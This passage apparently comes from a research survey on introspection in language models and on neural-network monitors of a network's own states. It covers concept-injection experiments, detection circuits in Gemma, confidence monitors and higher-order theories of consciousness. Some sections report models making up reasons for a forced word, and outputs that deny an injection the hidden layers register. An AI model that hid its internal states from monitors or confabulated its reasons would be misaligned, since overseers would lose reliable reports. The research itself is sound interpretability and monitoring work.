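In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models did well above chance at distinguishing the sentence from the concept, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But this does not require a signal that marks one as text and the other as thought. Lindsey suggests that the two instructions may activate different attention heads, some that retrieve the text and others that retrieve the concept.

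In a further experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the word was intentional. The model normally replied that it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced word, the model more often replied that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect.

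The model evidently used its earlier state to determine whether it had produced the word. This is better evidence of monitoring than noticing an injection, because the model used the earlier state as well as detecting it. The mechanism could still be simple. Attention could compare the word that appeared with the word the earlier state predicted, much as Pasquali and colleagues' comparator subtracted a network's output from its input. The effect was strongest at an earlier layer than in the other experiments, which suggests that Claude has several narrow mechanisms rather than one general one.

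### How a model notices an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. It used transcoders, which approximate part of a layer with many units that are easier to interpret, called features. The circuit it found has two stages. In the layers soon after the injection, large numbers of "evidence carrier" features respond, different ones for different concepts. These suppress a smaller set of later "gate" features, which normally promote the answer "no".

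When the researchers reset the main gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying only the gates' values from injected trials into normal ones made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. A single direction that favours "yes" cannot explain the whole effect, because for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between the two vectors and the negative of that difference.

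Many different concepts suppress the same gates, so the detection signal is partly separate from content. But many gate features respond to text in or just before negative answers, so they may represent "the answer is no" rather than "my state is normal". In that case, the circuit would resemble the threshold rule with a more sophisticated detector.

The base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant, claimed an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another model, the ability to tell the difference appeared with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. Training on any one subject in the preference data produced some of this ability, but training only on the better answers did not. So models don't seem to learn it from examples of introspection.

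Models can also be much better at detection than they appear. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector to the model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false positives.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided yes-or-no answers by injecting a concept at one of ten labelled tokens and asking the model which token, if any, had changed. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right token 44% to 66% of the time, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance.

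Two groups of attention heads accounted for most of the model's ability to report a change and its location. The first group affected whether the model reported a change, and a later group of one or two heads affected which location it reported. When the researchers replaced the first group's outputs with those from an injection at one token, and the second group's with those from an injection at another, the model named the second group's token on 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's on 3% to 5%.

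The model's answer thus depends on where the injection was made, a fact about its processing that isn't in the text. But the heads that select the location attend to the token just after the injection, and attention drawn to whatever stands out would produce the same result.

### Signals that the output hides

Lindsey kept injecting the concept while Claude wrote its answer, so the injection could have influenced the writing directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier part of the conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on the stored records of its earlier states.

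When the prompt gave a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included the document with Janus's argument and a summary of Lindsey's findings, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The logit lens, which applies the model's output head to its intermediate layers, showed that information about the injection was present even though the output mostly denied it. The probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers.

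The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, largely because the model reported an injection on 97% of the trials without one. Qwen did about as well when the researchers falsely told it in the prompt that they had retrained its weights, so the results did not depend on an accurate description of the intervention. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty.

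To test whether the model could tell which concept they had injected, the researchers gave it a numbered list of nine concepts. Perfect identification would carry log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of information. Near the last layer, the model's choices carried 0.61 bits with the plain prompt, 1.05 with the document and 1.66 with the best prompt. With the document, the model identified "programming" 99.7% of the time, but it chose "programming" on 43% of all trials and almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

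Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only a first-order ability, in which the injected representation persists and later processing uses it to answer the question. Their results do not require the model to represent that state as a state.

### Direct access and inference

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that language models detect directly that a concept has been injected but have to guess which one. Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 54% of coherent trials and Llama on 32%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

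When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Its wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas partial access to the content should have produced guesses that resembled the injected concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 43 words at one layer, as if continued injection had gradually pushed the model towards the concept. Stopping the injection before the answer began hardly changed detection, but the model mentioned the concept much less often for injections in later layers.

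These results suggest that a model can directly detect that something is unusual, but that the content it reports comes from inference or steering. The list experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder doesn't contradict this, because a lingering trace of "programming" could make that item on a list stand out even if the model had never identified it as an injected thought.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that injection at some layers made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. They focused on the layers where this did not happen. Even at one of those layers, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands on 29% of trials. It reported injections more often than it made such false claims, but the false claims show how easily a disturbance produces a "yes".

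Singh and colleagues tested more directly whether models detect interventions or anything unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which could distinguish injections from normal trials, often classified these trials as injections. Both models still failed to tell these trials from injections when the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer.

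Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a strange prompt also changes hidden states, so a model could have access to the change and still be confused about its source. The experiment therefore does not rule out access, but it is still evidence that these models lack a usable signal of where an unusual state came from.

### Training a model to detect injections

If detection relied on a general model of the system's own states, improving detection should improve other abilities that use the same model. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman (2026) tested this prediction with Gemma 3 27B in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*.

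They made concept vectors from 400 nouns, using 300 for training and keeping 50 for the final tests. They injected the vectors at strength 1, because the strengths of 2 to 4 that earlier work needed might be detectable from their size alone. They injected only while the model processed the prompt. They asked about detection and naming separately, so that a "yes" could not serve as a lead-in to naming the concept. They varied the wording of the prompts widely, and some prompts asked for "east" or "west" instead of yes or no.

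The researchers trained one copy of the model only to detect injections and another to both detect them and name the injected concept. They compared these copies with the original model, which was prompted to follow instructions and answer briefly.

| Measure | Original, prompted | Trained to detect | Trained to detect and name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects an injection | 37.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claims an injection when there is none | 75.4% | 0% | 0% |
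| Names the injected concept | 0% | 2.6% | 84.6% |
| Reports no concept when there is none | 51.8% | 50.6% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy at naming | 25.9% | 26.6% | 92.3% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the two rows above it, so the 26.6% should be compared with 92.3%, not 84.6%. Training on detection alone had almost no effect on naming. In trials without an injection, the model trained to detect injections always classified them correctly, but when asked to name the concept, if any, it correctly reported none only half the time. What it had learned for one kind of question was not available for a closely related one. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, this knowledge was *in* the system but not *for* it.

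Thompson and colleagues then tested control by adapting another of Lindsey's experiments. The model copied a sentence about an old photograph while following an instruction to think, or not to think, about a concept. They measured control as the difference between the two instructions in how closely the model's activations matched the concept's vector. Across 50 concepts, training on detection improved control slightly (p = 0.12) and training on naming reduced it slightly (p = 0.06), but neither change was statistically significant.

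In the last tests, the model had to say whether the injected concept was living, where one might find it, or what its opposite was, without naming the concept. Each test used only six concepts. The original model and the one trained on detection answered "living" for all six, including concrete and spears. The model trained on naming sometimes ignored the instruction and named the concept, and it gave "sadness" as the opposite of "emptiness". Because training didn't seem to help, the researchers ran no larger study.

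Six trials can reveal a complete failure, but they are too few to reliably detect a modest improvement. A model that was right 80% of the time would still get at least two of six wrong about a third of the time. The answers were poor enough to make a strong hidden ability unlikely, but the test could have missed a weak one.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that detecting and naming injections may have little to do with self-modeling. The evidence supports this for the abilities they trained, but it is weaker for the original model, because training might have added a shortcut that bypassed any self-model already there. They suggest reversing the experiment by training a model to control its thoughts and then testing whether it becomes better at detecting injections. If self-models developed to help with control, as proposed in attention schema theory, transfer should be more likely in that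 direction.

### Anomaly detection as a kind of monitoring

Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can be introspective. They count a model's detection of a change in its own activations as introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't simply put the change into words. The disagreement is partly about terms. The experiments give good evidence that some transformers contain a monitor in the broad sense, a component that responds when earlier states don't fit the context. That later layers read earlier ones is not enough to establish this. However, the experiments don't show that the model represents those states as its own.

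Anomaly detection is the better explanation of most of the results. It accounts for the wrong guesses of "apple", the confusion between prompts and injections, and why training models to detect injections didn't teach them to name the injected concepts. It explains less well how Claude used its earlier states to judge whether it had meant to say a word, so that experiment deserves replication in open models. Researchers also don't know what the detection circuit normally does, since nobody injects concepts during ordinary training. If the circuit also responded when a model recalled two conflicting facts, and the model became more cautious as a result, that would look much more like self-monitoring.

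The 2026 experiments found the ability to detect internal changes in open models with as few as 4 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to Claude or to the largest models. Prompting and small changes to a model could affect performance more than its size did. Lindsey found the best performance in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable Claude models in that study, but performance did not closely follow capability among the others. These studies therefore don't establish whether later commercial models are better at detecting changes to their own states, or whether any improvement would come from better monitoring or from reporting what they detect more often.

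## Separate monitors compared with networks that represent themselves

The detection circuit in Gemma developed inside the network it monitors, whereas the designers of the betting networks built a monitor and attached it. The table compares these and the other cases.

| System | What the self-representing part reads | What its training rewards | Can researchers disable it alone? | What uses its output |
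|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-AQUA | A trace of the program's reasoning | Nothing (hand-written) | Yes, but its designers did not test this | The component that repairs its knowledge |
| Betting networks | The first network's errors or hidden units | Good bets | Yes | Nothing in the network |
| Fleming and Daw's model | A second signal and the action | Nothing (the modellers supply its estimates) | Yes | The confidence report |
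| Phua's agents | Recurrent units, workspace summary, action scores, uncertainty | Predicting the agent's own mistakes | Yes | The bet, but not the choice of action |
| MAPS | Errors in reconstructing its input features | Predicting above-average rewards | Yes | Nothing during play |
| Self-modeling classifiers | The hidden layer, or a later one | Matching the layer's activations | Yes | Nothing |
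| Ball game with a given schema | The spotlight's position, drawn by the program | Nothing (supplied) | Yes, but tracking suffers | The policy |
| Learned attention schemas | What attention has selected | Predicting attention, and the main task | Not cleanly, because the same module masks attention | The attention mechanism |
| NextLat | The current state and next token | Predicting the next state | Yes | Optional drafting |
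| P(IK) | The model's state after the question | Predicting the share of right answers | The head, but not its effects on the model | Nothing in the model |
| Stated confidence | The text and the model's states | Accurate confidence | No | Later tokens and the user |
| Gemma's detection circuit | States disturbed by an injection | Nothing specific | Partly | The model's yes-or-no report |

Lesions are cleanest when the main task doesn't use the damaged part's output, as with Phua's self-model. The more a system relies on its self-model, as the agent in the ball game does, the harder it is to remove that model without harming type-1 performance.

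### How much a monitor can know

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, measures how much confidence reveals about accuracy in bits. If a proportion p of answers are right, the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The information in confidence is the average amount by which it reduces this uncertainty. In one of Dayan's examples, a person judged which way a faint pattern was tilted:

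| Confidence | Trials | Right | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 420 | 415 | 0.093 |
| Low | 578 | 440 | 0.793 |
| All trials | 998 | 855 | 0.593 |

The uncertainty left after seeing the confidence rating averages 0.499 bits, weighted by the number of trials. The rating therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.094 bits, about a sixth of the original amount.

Now let R be whether a network's answer is right, h its hidden state and m a monitor's output. If everything the monitor learns about the question comes through h, then

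I(R; m) ≤ I(R; h),

where I is the information one quantity carries about another. This is the data-processing inequality. Processing can discard information or make it easier to use, but cannot add any, so a larger or better-trained monitor faces the same limit. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applies the inequality to a language model's answers, which cannot carry more information about the right answer than the model's internal state does. That state in turn cannot carry more than the prompt. Adding retrieved documents or the results of a calculation to the prompt can raise the limit.

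Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half hard. It gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Its hidden state shows whether a question is easy, but its answer doesn't.

| What the monitor reads | Information about correctness (bits) |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0 |
| The hidden state | 0.17 |
| The hidden state, and a second network's answers to hard questions | 0.43 |
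| Whether the answer is right | 0.81 |

The third row assumes that the second network gets 90% of hard questions right and that its mistakes are unrelated to the first network's. When the two disagree, the first network's answer has a 12% chance of being right.

A simple readout could not reach 0.43 bits at this accuracy. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, show that a classifier's accuracy sets a minimum and a maximum on the information it can transmit. At 75% accuracy, a classifier reaches the maximum if it is certain half the time and guesses otherwise, and its confidence then provides 0.31 bits about whether its answer is correct. A monitor with its own evidence can exceed this because it can conclude that an answer is probably wrong.

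### What the limit allows

The inequality allows a monitor to use facts that the first-order network has not learned. For example, if a hidden state shows that the question is about Australia's capital and that the answer will be Sydney, a monitor that has learned that the capital is Canberra can detect the mistake.

It can be hard to tell whether a probe is reading an answer from a network or computing it itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the first digit of the correct sum from a model's hidden states even when the model's answer was wrong. The probes might have learned to add the numbers themselves, but they were accurate only in deeper layers, which suggests that the model had computed the right sum and then failed to output it.

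A model's hidden state can reveal more than its answer, but it cannot contain more information than all the text the model has read, because that text and the fixed weights determine the state. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared predictions from hidden states and from text, using responses in which a model had not yet stated its answer after 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text and 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies. Across questions, however, predictions from the hidden states were no better than those from a language model fine-tuned to read the same text. The main advantage of reading hidden states may therefore be that the network has already done much of the computation.

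### A second view of the question

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used one language model to measure how improbable the words in another model's answer were. On MMLU, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty about its words. The second model did not have to be larger. When Qwen-7B scored answers by OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own uncertainty.

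Model size does not by itself measure knowledge, though. Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo only 56%, so Qwen often knew the answer when OLMo didn't. On trivia questions with a supporting passage, Llama-3-8B's probabilities for its own words predicted its accuracy better (0.89) than Qwen-7B's did (0.77). Gorbett and Jana also did not compare the second model with a probe trained on the first model's hidden states, so their results do not show that the second model exceeded the data-processing limit.

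Xiao and colleagues provide more evidence that knowing the answer matters. When they trained two large models to judge answers as well as questions, Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama did. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

A second view helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the yes-or-no example, a second network that made the same mistakes would always agree with the first and add nothing. Networks that share weights are more likely to make the same mistakes. Some reinforcement learning agents use two critics, networks that estimate future reward, and rely on the lower estimate to avoid overoptimism. *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021) reports that giving both critics the same recurrent module made their estimates highly correlated. This could defeat the safeguard, because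 taking the lower of two nearly equal estimates changes little.

In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) tested how much a monitor gains from processing the input itself. Their monitor learned to predict the probability that an image classifier gave to the true class. One version used features from the frozen classifier. The other had its own copy of the layers that produce those features, which could be trained for the monitor's task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the version without the copy scored 71.3% for detecting errors, the same as the classifier's highest class probability, while the version with the copy scored 73.6%. On handwritten digits, the copy raised the score from 44.5% to 45.5%. The copy doubled the total computation, but the monitor still detected errors better than an ensemble of two classifiers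 did.

### Training the monitor inside or beside the network

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, compared a separate monitor with confidence trained into a language model's own weights. While Qwen3-8B learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, they saved its hidden states and recorded which answers were right. They used this data to train the monitor, a small four-layer network called the companion, without changing the language model. Two other methods rewarded the language model for stating its confidence accurately. One used the Brier penalty of Damani and colleagues, and the other applied the confidence reward only to the tokens that state it.

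| Method | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 63.8% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Companion trained afterwards | 63.8% | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Stated, Brier penalty | 53.9% | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Stated, separate reward | 58.8% | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

Ni and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of the stated-confidence methods to interference between the two goals. Damani and colleagues had found almost no such loss on questions about facts, so the loss may depend on the task. The companion differed from the other methods in its training as well as its separate weights, because it learned directly from right-or-wrong labels while they used reinforcement learning. Training a confidence head on the same labels, with and without letting its gradient reach the model, would isolate the effect of separate weights.

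The companion adds only 0.2 milliseconds to the 372 it takes to generate an answer. Training an identical companion after the model had finished learning required 14 hours of computing to generate new answers, and that companion's confidence estimates were less accurate. Ni and colleagues suggest that a monitor benefits from the model's early mistakes, which become rare as the model improves.

A separate monitor can go out of date if the model keeps learning. Ni and colleagues trained each companion on data up to one of three stages and tested it on the model from another stage. The AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89. The companions transferred less reliably to later versions of the model trained with the Brier penalty, probably because that training had changed the hidden states more.

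Training the network itself can change what its hidden state contains, whereas training a separate monitor on a frozen network cannot. *ConfTuner* (2025) gives this as a reason to train a model to state its confidence instead of attaching a classifier, since the model can learn to keep information about its reliability in its final state. In terms of the inequality, this raises I(R; h). But a self-modeling network can also learn to make its states easier to predict by making them less informative. Learning to monitor can improve the main task too. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for checking its own answers became about as good at producing answers as a model trained in the usual way.

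### A test that controls for size

The best-controlled comparison of separate and shared networks concerns critics, which estimate an agent's future reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that agents often use one set of features both to choose actions and to estimate reward, which saves computation but can force a compromise between the two tasks. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested separate and shared networks of different sizes on a set of video games. Separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

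Choosing an action and predicting total reward can require different information. For example, a robot that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line only needs to know whether the current part is defective to choose an action, but it also needs to know how many parts remain to predict its total reward. In the games, the critic's features carried more information about the particular level than the actor's, and such information can lead an actor to memorize levels instead of learning a general skill.

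The actor and critic influenced each other even though they had separate weights. The critic's estimates affected how the actor learned, and the actor then collected experience that contained more of the information the critic needed. The result may not apply to confidence estimation, because a critic predicts reward rather than whether an answer is right. Nobody appears to have published an equally controlled comparison of separate and shared monitors of correctness.

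### One state or two

Philosophers disagree about whether the awareness that makes a mental state conscious belongs to a separate state. Rosenthal holds that it does, while Uriah Kriegel, developing Brentano's view, holds that a conscious state represents itself. For Brentano, hearing a tone is primarily about the tone and secondarily about the hearing itself.

The regress argument is an objection to Rosenthal's claim that higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious and so don't each need a further thought about them. Kriegel accepts that unconscious mental states exist but argues that awareness of one's own experience is part of what the experience is like. A person looking at the sky is dimly aware of seeing it, and Kriegel holds that this awareness is itself conscious. If a separate state provided that awareness, yet another state would have to represent it, and so on without end.

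Rosenthal can reply that people notice this awareness only when they introspect, because that is when a further thought makes the higher-order thought conscious. The regress therefore threatens his theory only if inner awareness is conscious even when nobody is introspecting. Reports cannot easily settle this, because asking people for them prompts introspection.

Self-representation seems to face a regress too. If a state represents all of itself, it must also represent the fact that it represents itself, and so on. Kriegel answers that one part of the state directly represents another part and so indirectly represents the whole, as a painting of the front of a house also depicts the house.

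The misrepresentation argument starts from the fact that when two states are separate, one can be wrong about the other. Suppose a person's visual state represents red, but her higher-order thought is that she is seeing green. Rosenthal says her experience is like seeing green. In a harder case, she has the thought but no visual state at all. Rosenthal accepts that she would still seem to herself to be seeing green. Critics such as Ned Block object that his theory was supposed to explain what makes a state conscious, and here the state does not exist. Rosenthal replies that consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears, and that a person can be aware of something that doesn't exist.

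A state that represents itself always has a target, so self-representation avoids the harder case. But it can still misrepresent itself, as the sentence "This sentence has ten words" does. On Kriegel's view, one part of a state could misdescribe another. A defender of his view could require the parts to match before the whole state counts as conscious, but a defender of separate states could add the same requirement.

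Rosenthal also argues for separate states on the grounds that one state cannot be both a doubt and an affirmation. Someone who consciously doubts that it will rain does not affirm that it will, but in being aware of the doubt, she affirms that she is doubting. Kriegel's division into parts suggests a reply, since different parts might have different attitudes. But the more independent the parts are, the less this differs from having two connected states.

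Neural networks raise the same problem of how to count states. One could count a self-modeling classifier's prediction and the activations it describes as two states or as two parts of one state, and the network would work the same way. The prediction can be wrong in either case, even though it comes from the same network as the activations. A separate monitor can also keep producing output after its target has gone, as Phua's self-model did when its workspace was empty.

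## Whether any of these systems meets a higher-order requirement

The higher-order requirement is that a system represent its own states as its states. Whether a system meets it depends more on what the representing part does than on whether we count one state or two. One way to test this is to divide the requirement into four conditions and check each against the system's wiring, training and behaviour.

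### Four conditions

Suppose a network decides whether a photograph shows a dog, and a monitor reads its hidden state. The monitor meets the requirement if it satisfies these conditions:

- **Information:** its output carries information about the hidden state.
- **Function:** its job is to track the hidden state, not the dog.
- **Error:** it can be wrong about the hidden state.
- **Use:** the network uses the output as information about itself, for example by looking again when the output is low.

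The information condition is very weak, because each layer of any network carries information about the one before. In *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025) warn that counting every transformation from one layer to the next as a metarepresentation would make the idea trivial.

A component's function depends on what training rewarded it for, or on what other components use it for. A researcher can test whether a component monitors the network's hidden state by disturbing that state while leaving the input unchanged. For example, a component that detects fog in photographs might predict the network's mistakes well, but it tracks the weather. If noise disrupted the hidden state while the network processed a clear photograph, a monitor of the hidden state should respond, but the fog detector would not.

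The error condition requires a standard that the monitor can fail to meet. If the monitor indicates that the hidden state is reliable when that state is mostly noise, the monitor is wrong, even if the network happens to answer correctly.

Confidence is a difficult case because "my answer 'dog' is right" is true exactly when the photograph shows a dog, so one can often interpret a confidence value as a claim about the photograph instead of the network. The two interpretations imply different values when two networks receive the same photograph and only one is likely to identify it. A monitor of the network should then give a different value for each.

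The use condition captures the words "as its states". *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* distinguishes representing a representation from representing it *as* a representation. A photocopy of a map shows the same streets as the map, but a note that the map is out of date represents it as a map. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* suggests that a system treats its states as representations if it can detect when they are in error. This does not require a concept of oneself, but some higher-order theories require more. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* lists among their examples the thought that it is *I* who sees red. No system described so far clearly has anything like that thought.

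### What particular theories add

Perceptual reality monitoring, a theory that Hakwan Lau defends, requires a monitor that distinguishes between possible sources of activity in the visual system. These sources include an object in view, an object that has just disappeared, imagination, expectation and random noise. According to the theory, the monitor works automatically, and a perception becomes conscious when the monitor identifies it as reliable.

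According to Butlin and colleagues, the theory's advocates also require the mechanism to feed a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions, because perception is hard to disbelieve. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal.

In a 2006 experiment, Lau and Richard Passingham found two ways of masking a shape that left people equally good at identifying it but not equally likely to report having seen it. Higher-order theorists take this as evidence that awareness depends on something besides the ability to do the task. However, the masks might also have changed how much evidence people wanted before reporting that they saw something.

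Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, offers a mathematical model of such reports. Perceptual states W represent what is there, such as a left-tilted or right-tilted pattern. Above them is an awareness state A, which represents only whether there is any perceptual content. Given sensory input X, its probability is

P(A | X) ∝ P(A) Σ P(W | A) P(X | W),

where the sum is over all the perceptual states. In one of Fleming's simulations, each of two feature signals averages 0.5 when no pattern is present. When a pattern is present, the signal for its tilt averages 1.5, and the noise in each signal has a standard deviation of 1. If presence and absence are equally likely, and so are the two tilts, the formula gives these results for two possible inputs:

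| Left signal | Right signal | Probability that a pattern is present | Probability that it tilts right, if present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

An observer who receives signals of −1 and 1 would report seeing nothing, but if a pattern was present and she had to guess its tilt, she would probably be right. Fleming therefore predicts that disabling the awareness state could leave performance intact, as in blindsight.

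"Present" can describe the observer as well as the world, as a thought experiment of Fleming's illustrates. A person in a dark room hears that there may have been a faint flash, and her early visual activity is the same whether her eyes are open or closed. If they were closed, she can be sure that she didn't see a flash, although there may have been one. Her judgement about whether she saw a flash therefore depends on what she knows about her own senses.

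Cleeremans's self-organizing metarepresentational account adds the requirement that a system learn to model its own activity. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* illustrates this with a frightened child who complains of a stomach ache and gets to stay at home. She need not know why she does this as long as it works. When a parent becomes irritated, the routine has unexpected consequences, which give her brain a reason to model what it is doing. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that the account also emphasizes learning to model other agents, which seems beyond all but the most socially sophisticated animals. The account does not rule out an AI system that operates among other agents and learns to model them.

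### Four indicators of consciousness

Butlin and colleagues turned perceptual reality monitoring and Fleming's model into four of their fourteen indicators. They assumed for their study that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness.

| Indicator | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HOT-1 | "Generative, top-down or noisy perception modules" | A monitor that separates signal from noise is needed only if perceptual activity can have different sources |
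| HOT-2 | "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise" | This is the main condition that these theories consider necessary |
| HOT-3 | "Agency guided by a general belief-formation and action selection system", together with "a strong disposition to update beliefs in accordance with the outputs of metacognitive monitoring" | Labelling a perception as real means little unless the system tends to believe it and act on it |
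| HOT-4 | "Sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'" | Experiencing a tulip's red requires some grasp of its similarity to an apple's red and its difference from a leaf's green |

"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (2023) concluded that no existing AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness. It described HOT-4 as relatively easy to meet, because all deep networks use smooth codes and standard methods can make those codes sparse. Lau had suggested that generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to distinguish real data from another network's imitations, might meet HOT-1 and HOT-2. But advocates of perceptual reality monitoring denied that current systems met all of the theory's conditions, and they emphasized the requirement behind HOT-3.

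The 2023 work's detailed case study of language models examined global workspace theory instead. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) presents the indicators as a way to inform one's degree of belief that a particular system is conscious.

It isn't obvious how to apply HOT-1 and HOT-2 to a language model that reads only text. The model receives each token exactly, so it has no sensory noise to detect. The closest equivalent may be the difference between recalling a fact and guessing one. A monitor that tracks this difference could meet the four general conditions without meeting HOT-2, which concerns perception.

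### Reward prediction errors

Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that a very common learning signal already represents a representation. Suppose a monkey expects 4 drops of juice from an action and gets 6. The reward prediction error is

δ = 6 − 4 = 2.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation rises from 4 to 4.2. On Shea's account, the signal has two contents. It indicates that the stored expectation differs from the reward by 2, and it instructs the system to raise the expectation in proportion.

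Recordings from monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons carry such a signal. The neurons fired more when juice arrived without warning. When a cue regularly came about a second before the juice, they fired more at the cue and did not respond to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped. Neurons that signaled only reward would have responded to the juice whether or not the monkey expected it.

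Under Shea's test, a signal is a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. Saying that the price on a tag is higher than last week's describes the tag's content, but saying that a dot-matrix printer printed it describes only the tag. A reward prediction error passes the test because it is correct only if the reward expectation has a certain value.

Shea's interpretation, that the error is about the stored expectation, fits the signal's role better than the view that it is about the world and indicates only that the reward was better than usual. Suppose damage raises the stored expectation from 4 drops to 6 while the average reward stays at 4. A reward of 6 drops then produces an error of 0. That error would be wrong if it indicated that the reward was no better than usual, but it is right about the stored expectation, which is what the learning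 rule has to correct.

If Shea is right, rodents and perhaps insects have metarepresentations, and so do many simple reinforcement learning programs. One could extend the argument to the error that trains an ordinary image classifier, which also indicates how far an output is from its target and which way to change it. The signal meets a modest version of the use condition, because the system uses it to correct its own expectation. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* cautions that Shea's case concerns signals scientists have found in the brain and a single estimate of reward. Theories on which the whole brain works by prediction involve more complicated errors, which may not exist.

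A higher-order theorist can accept Shea's conclusion without attributing consciousness to every system that learns from reward. A reward prediction error concerns an expected reward, while higher-order theories require a representation of a perception or thought. But the theorist can then no longer treat metarepresentation alone as sufficient for consciousness.

### Applying the conditions to each system

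Most of the systems in the table below meet the information and error conditions. They differ mainly in function and use.

| System | Condition it fails | Condition left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-AQUA | None | None |
| Betting network with a comparator | Use: its output is the bet, which nothing else reads | None |
| Betting network in the card game | Function: it predicts whether a card will pay. Use: nothing reads the bet | None |
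| Simple readout of confidence | Function: the signal is about the dots | Use |
| Fleming and Daw's second inference | None | Use: confidence does not feed back into the decision, though it might in people |
| Phua's self-model | Use: it sets the bet but never affects the choice | None |
| MAPS | Function: it predicts above-average rewards. Use: nothing reads the bets during play | None |
| Self-modeling classifiers | Use: nothing reads the predictions | Function: they may only copy |
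| Ball game with a given schema | None | Information: the spotlight may not count as an internal state |
| Learned attention schemas | None | Function: they may model what attention selects, such as a ghost |
| NextLat | Use, except in drafting | Function: it may model the text |
| P(IK) | Use: nothing in the model reads it | Function: it partly tracks how hard questions are |
| Stated confidence | None | Function, for the same reason. Use: later text may or may not depend on it |
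| Gemma's detection circuit | None | Function: it may represent "the answer is no". Use: it affects a report, but may do nothing else |

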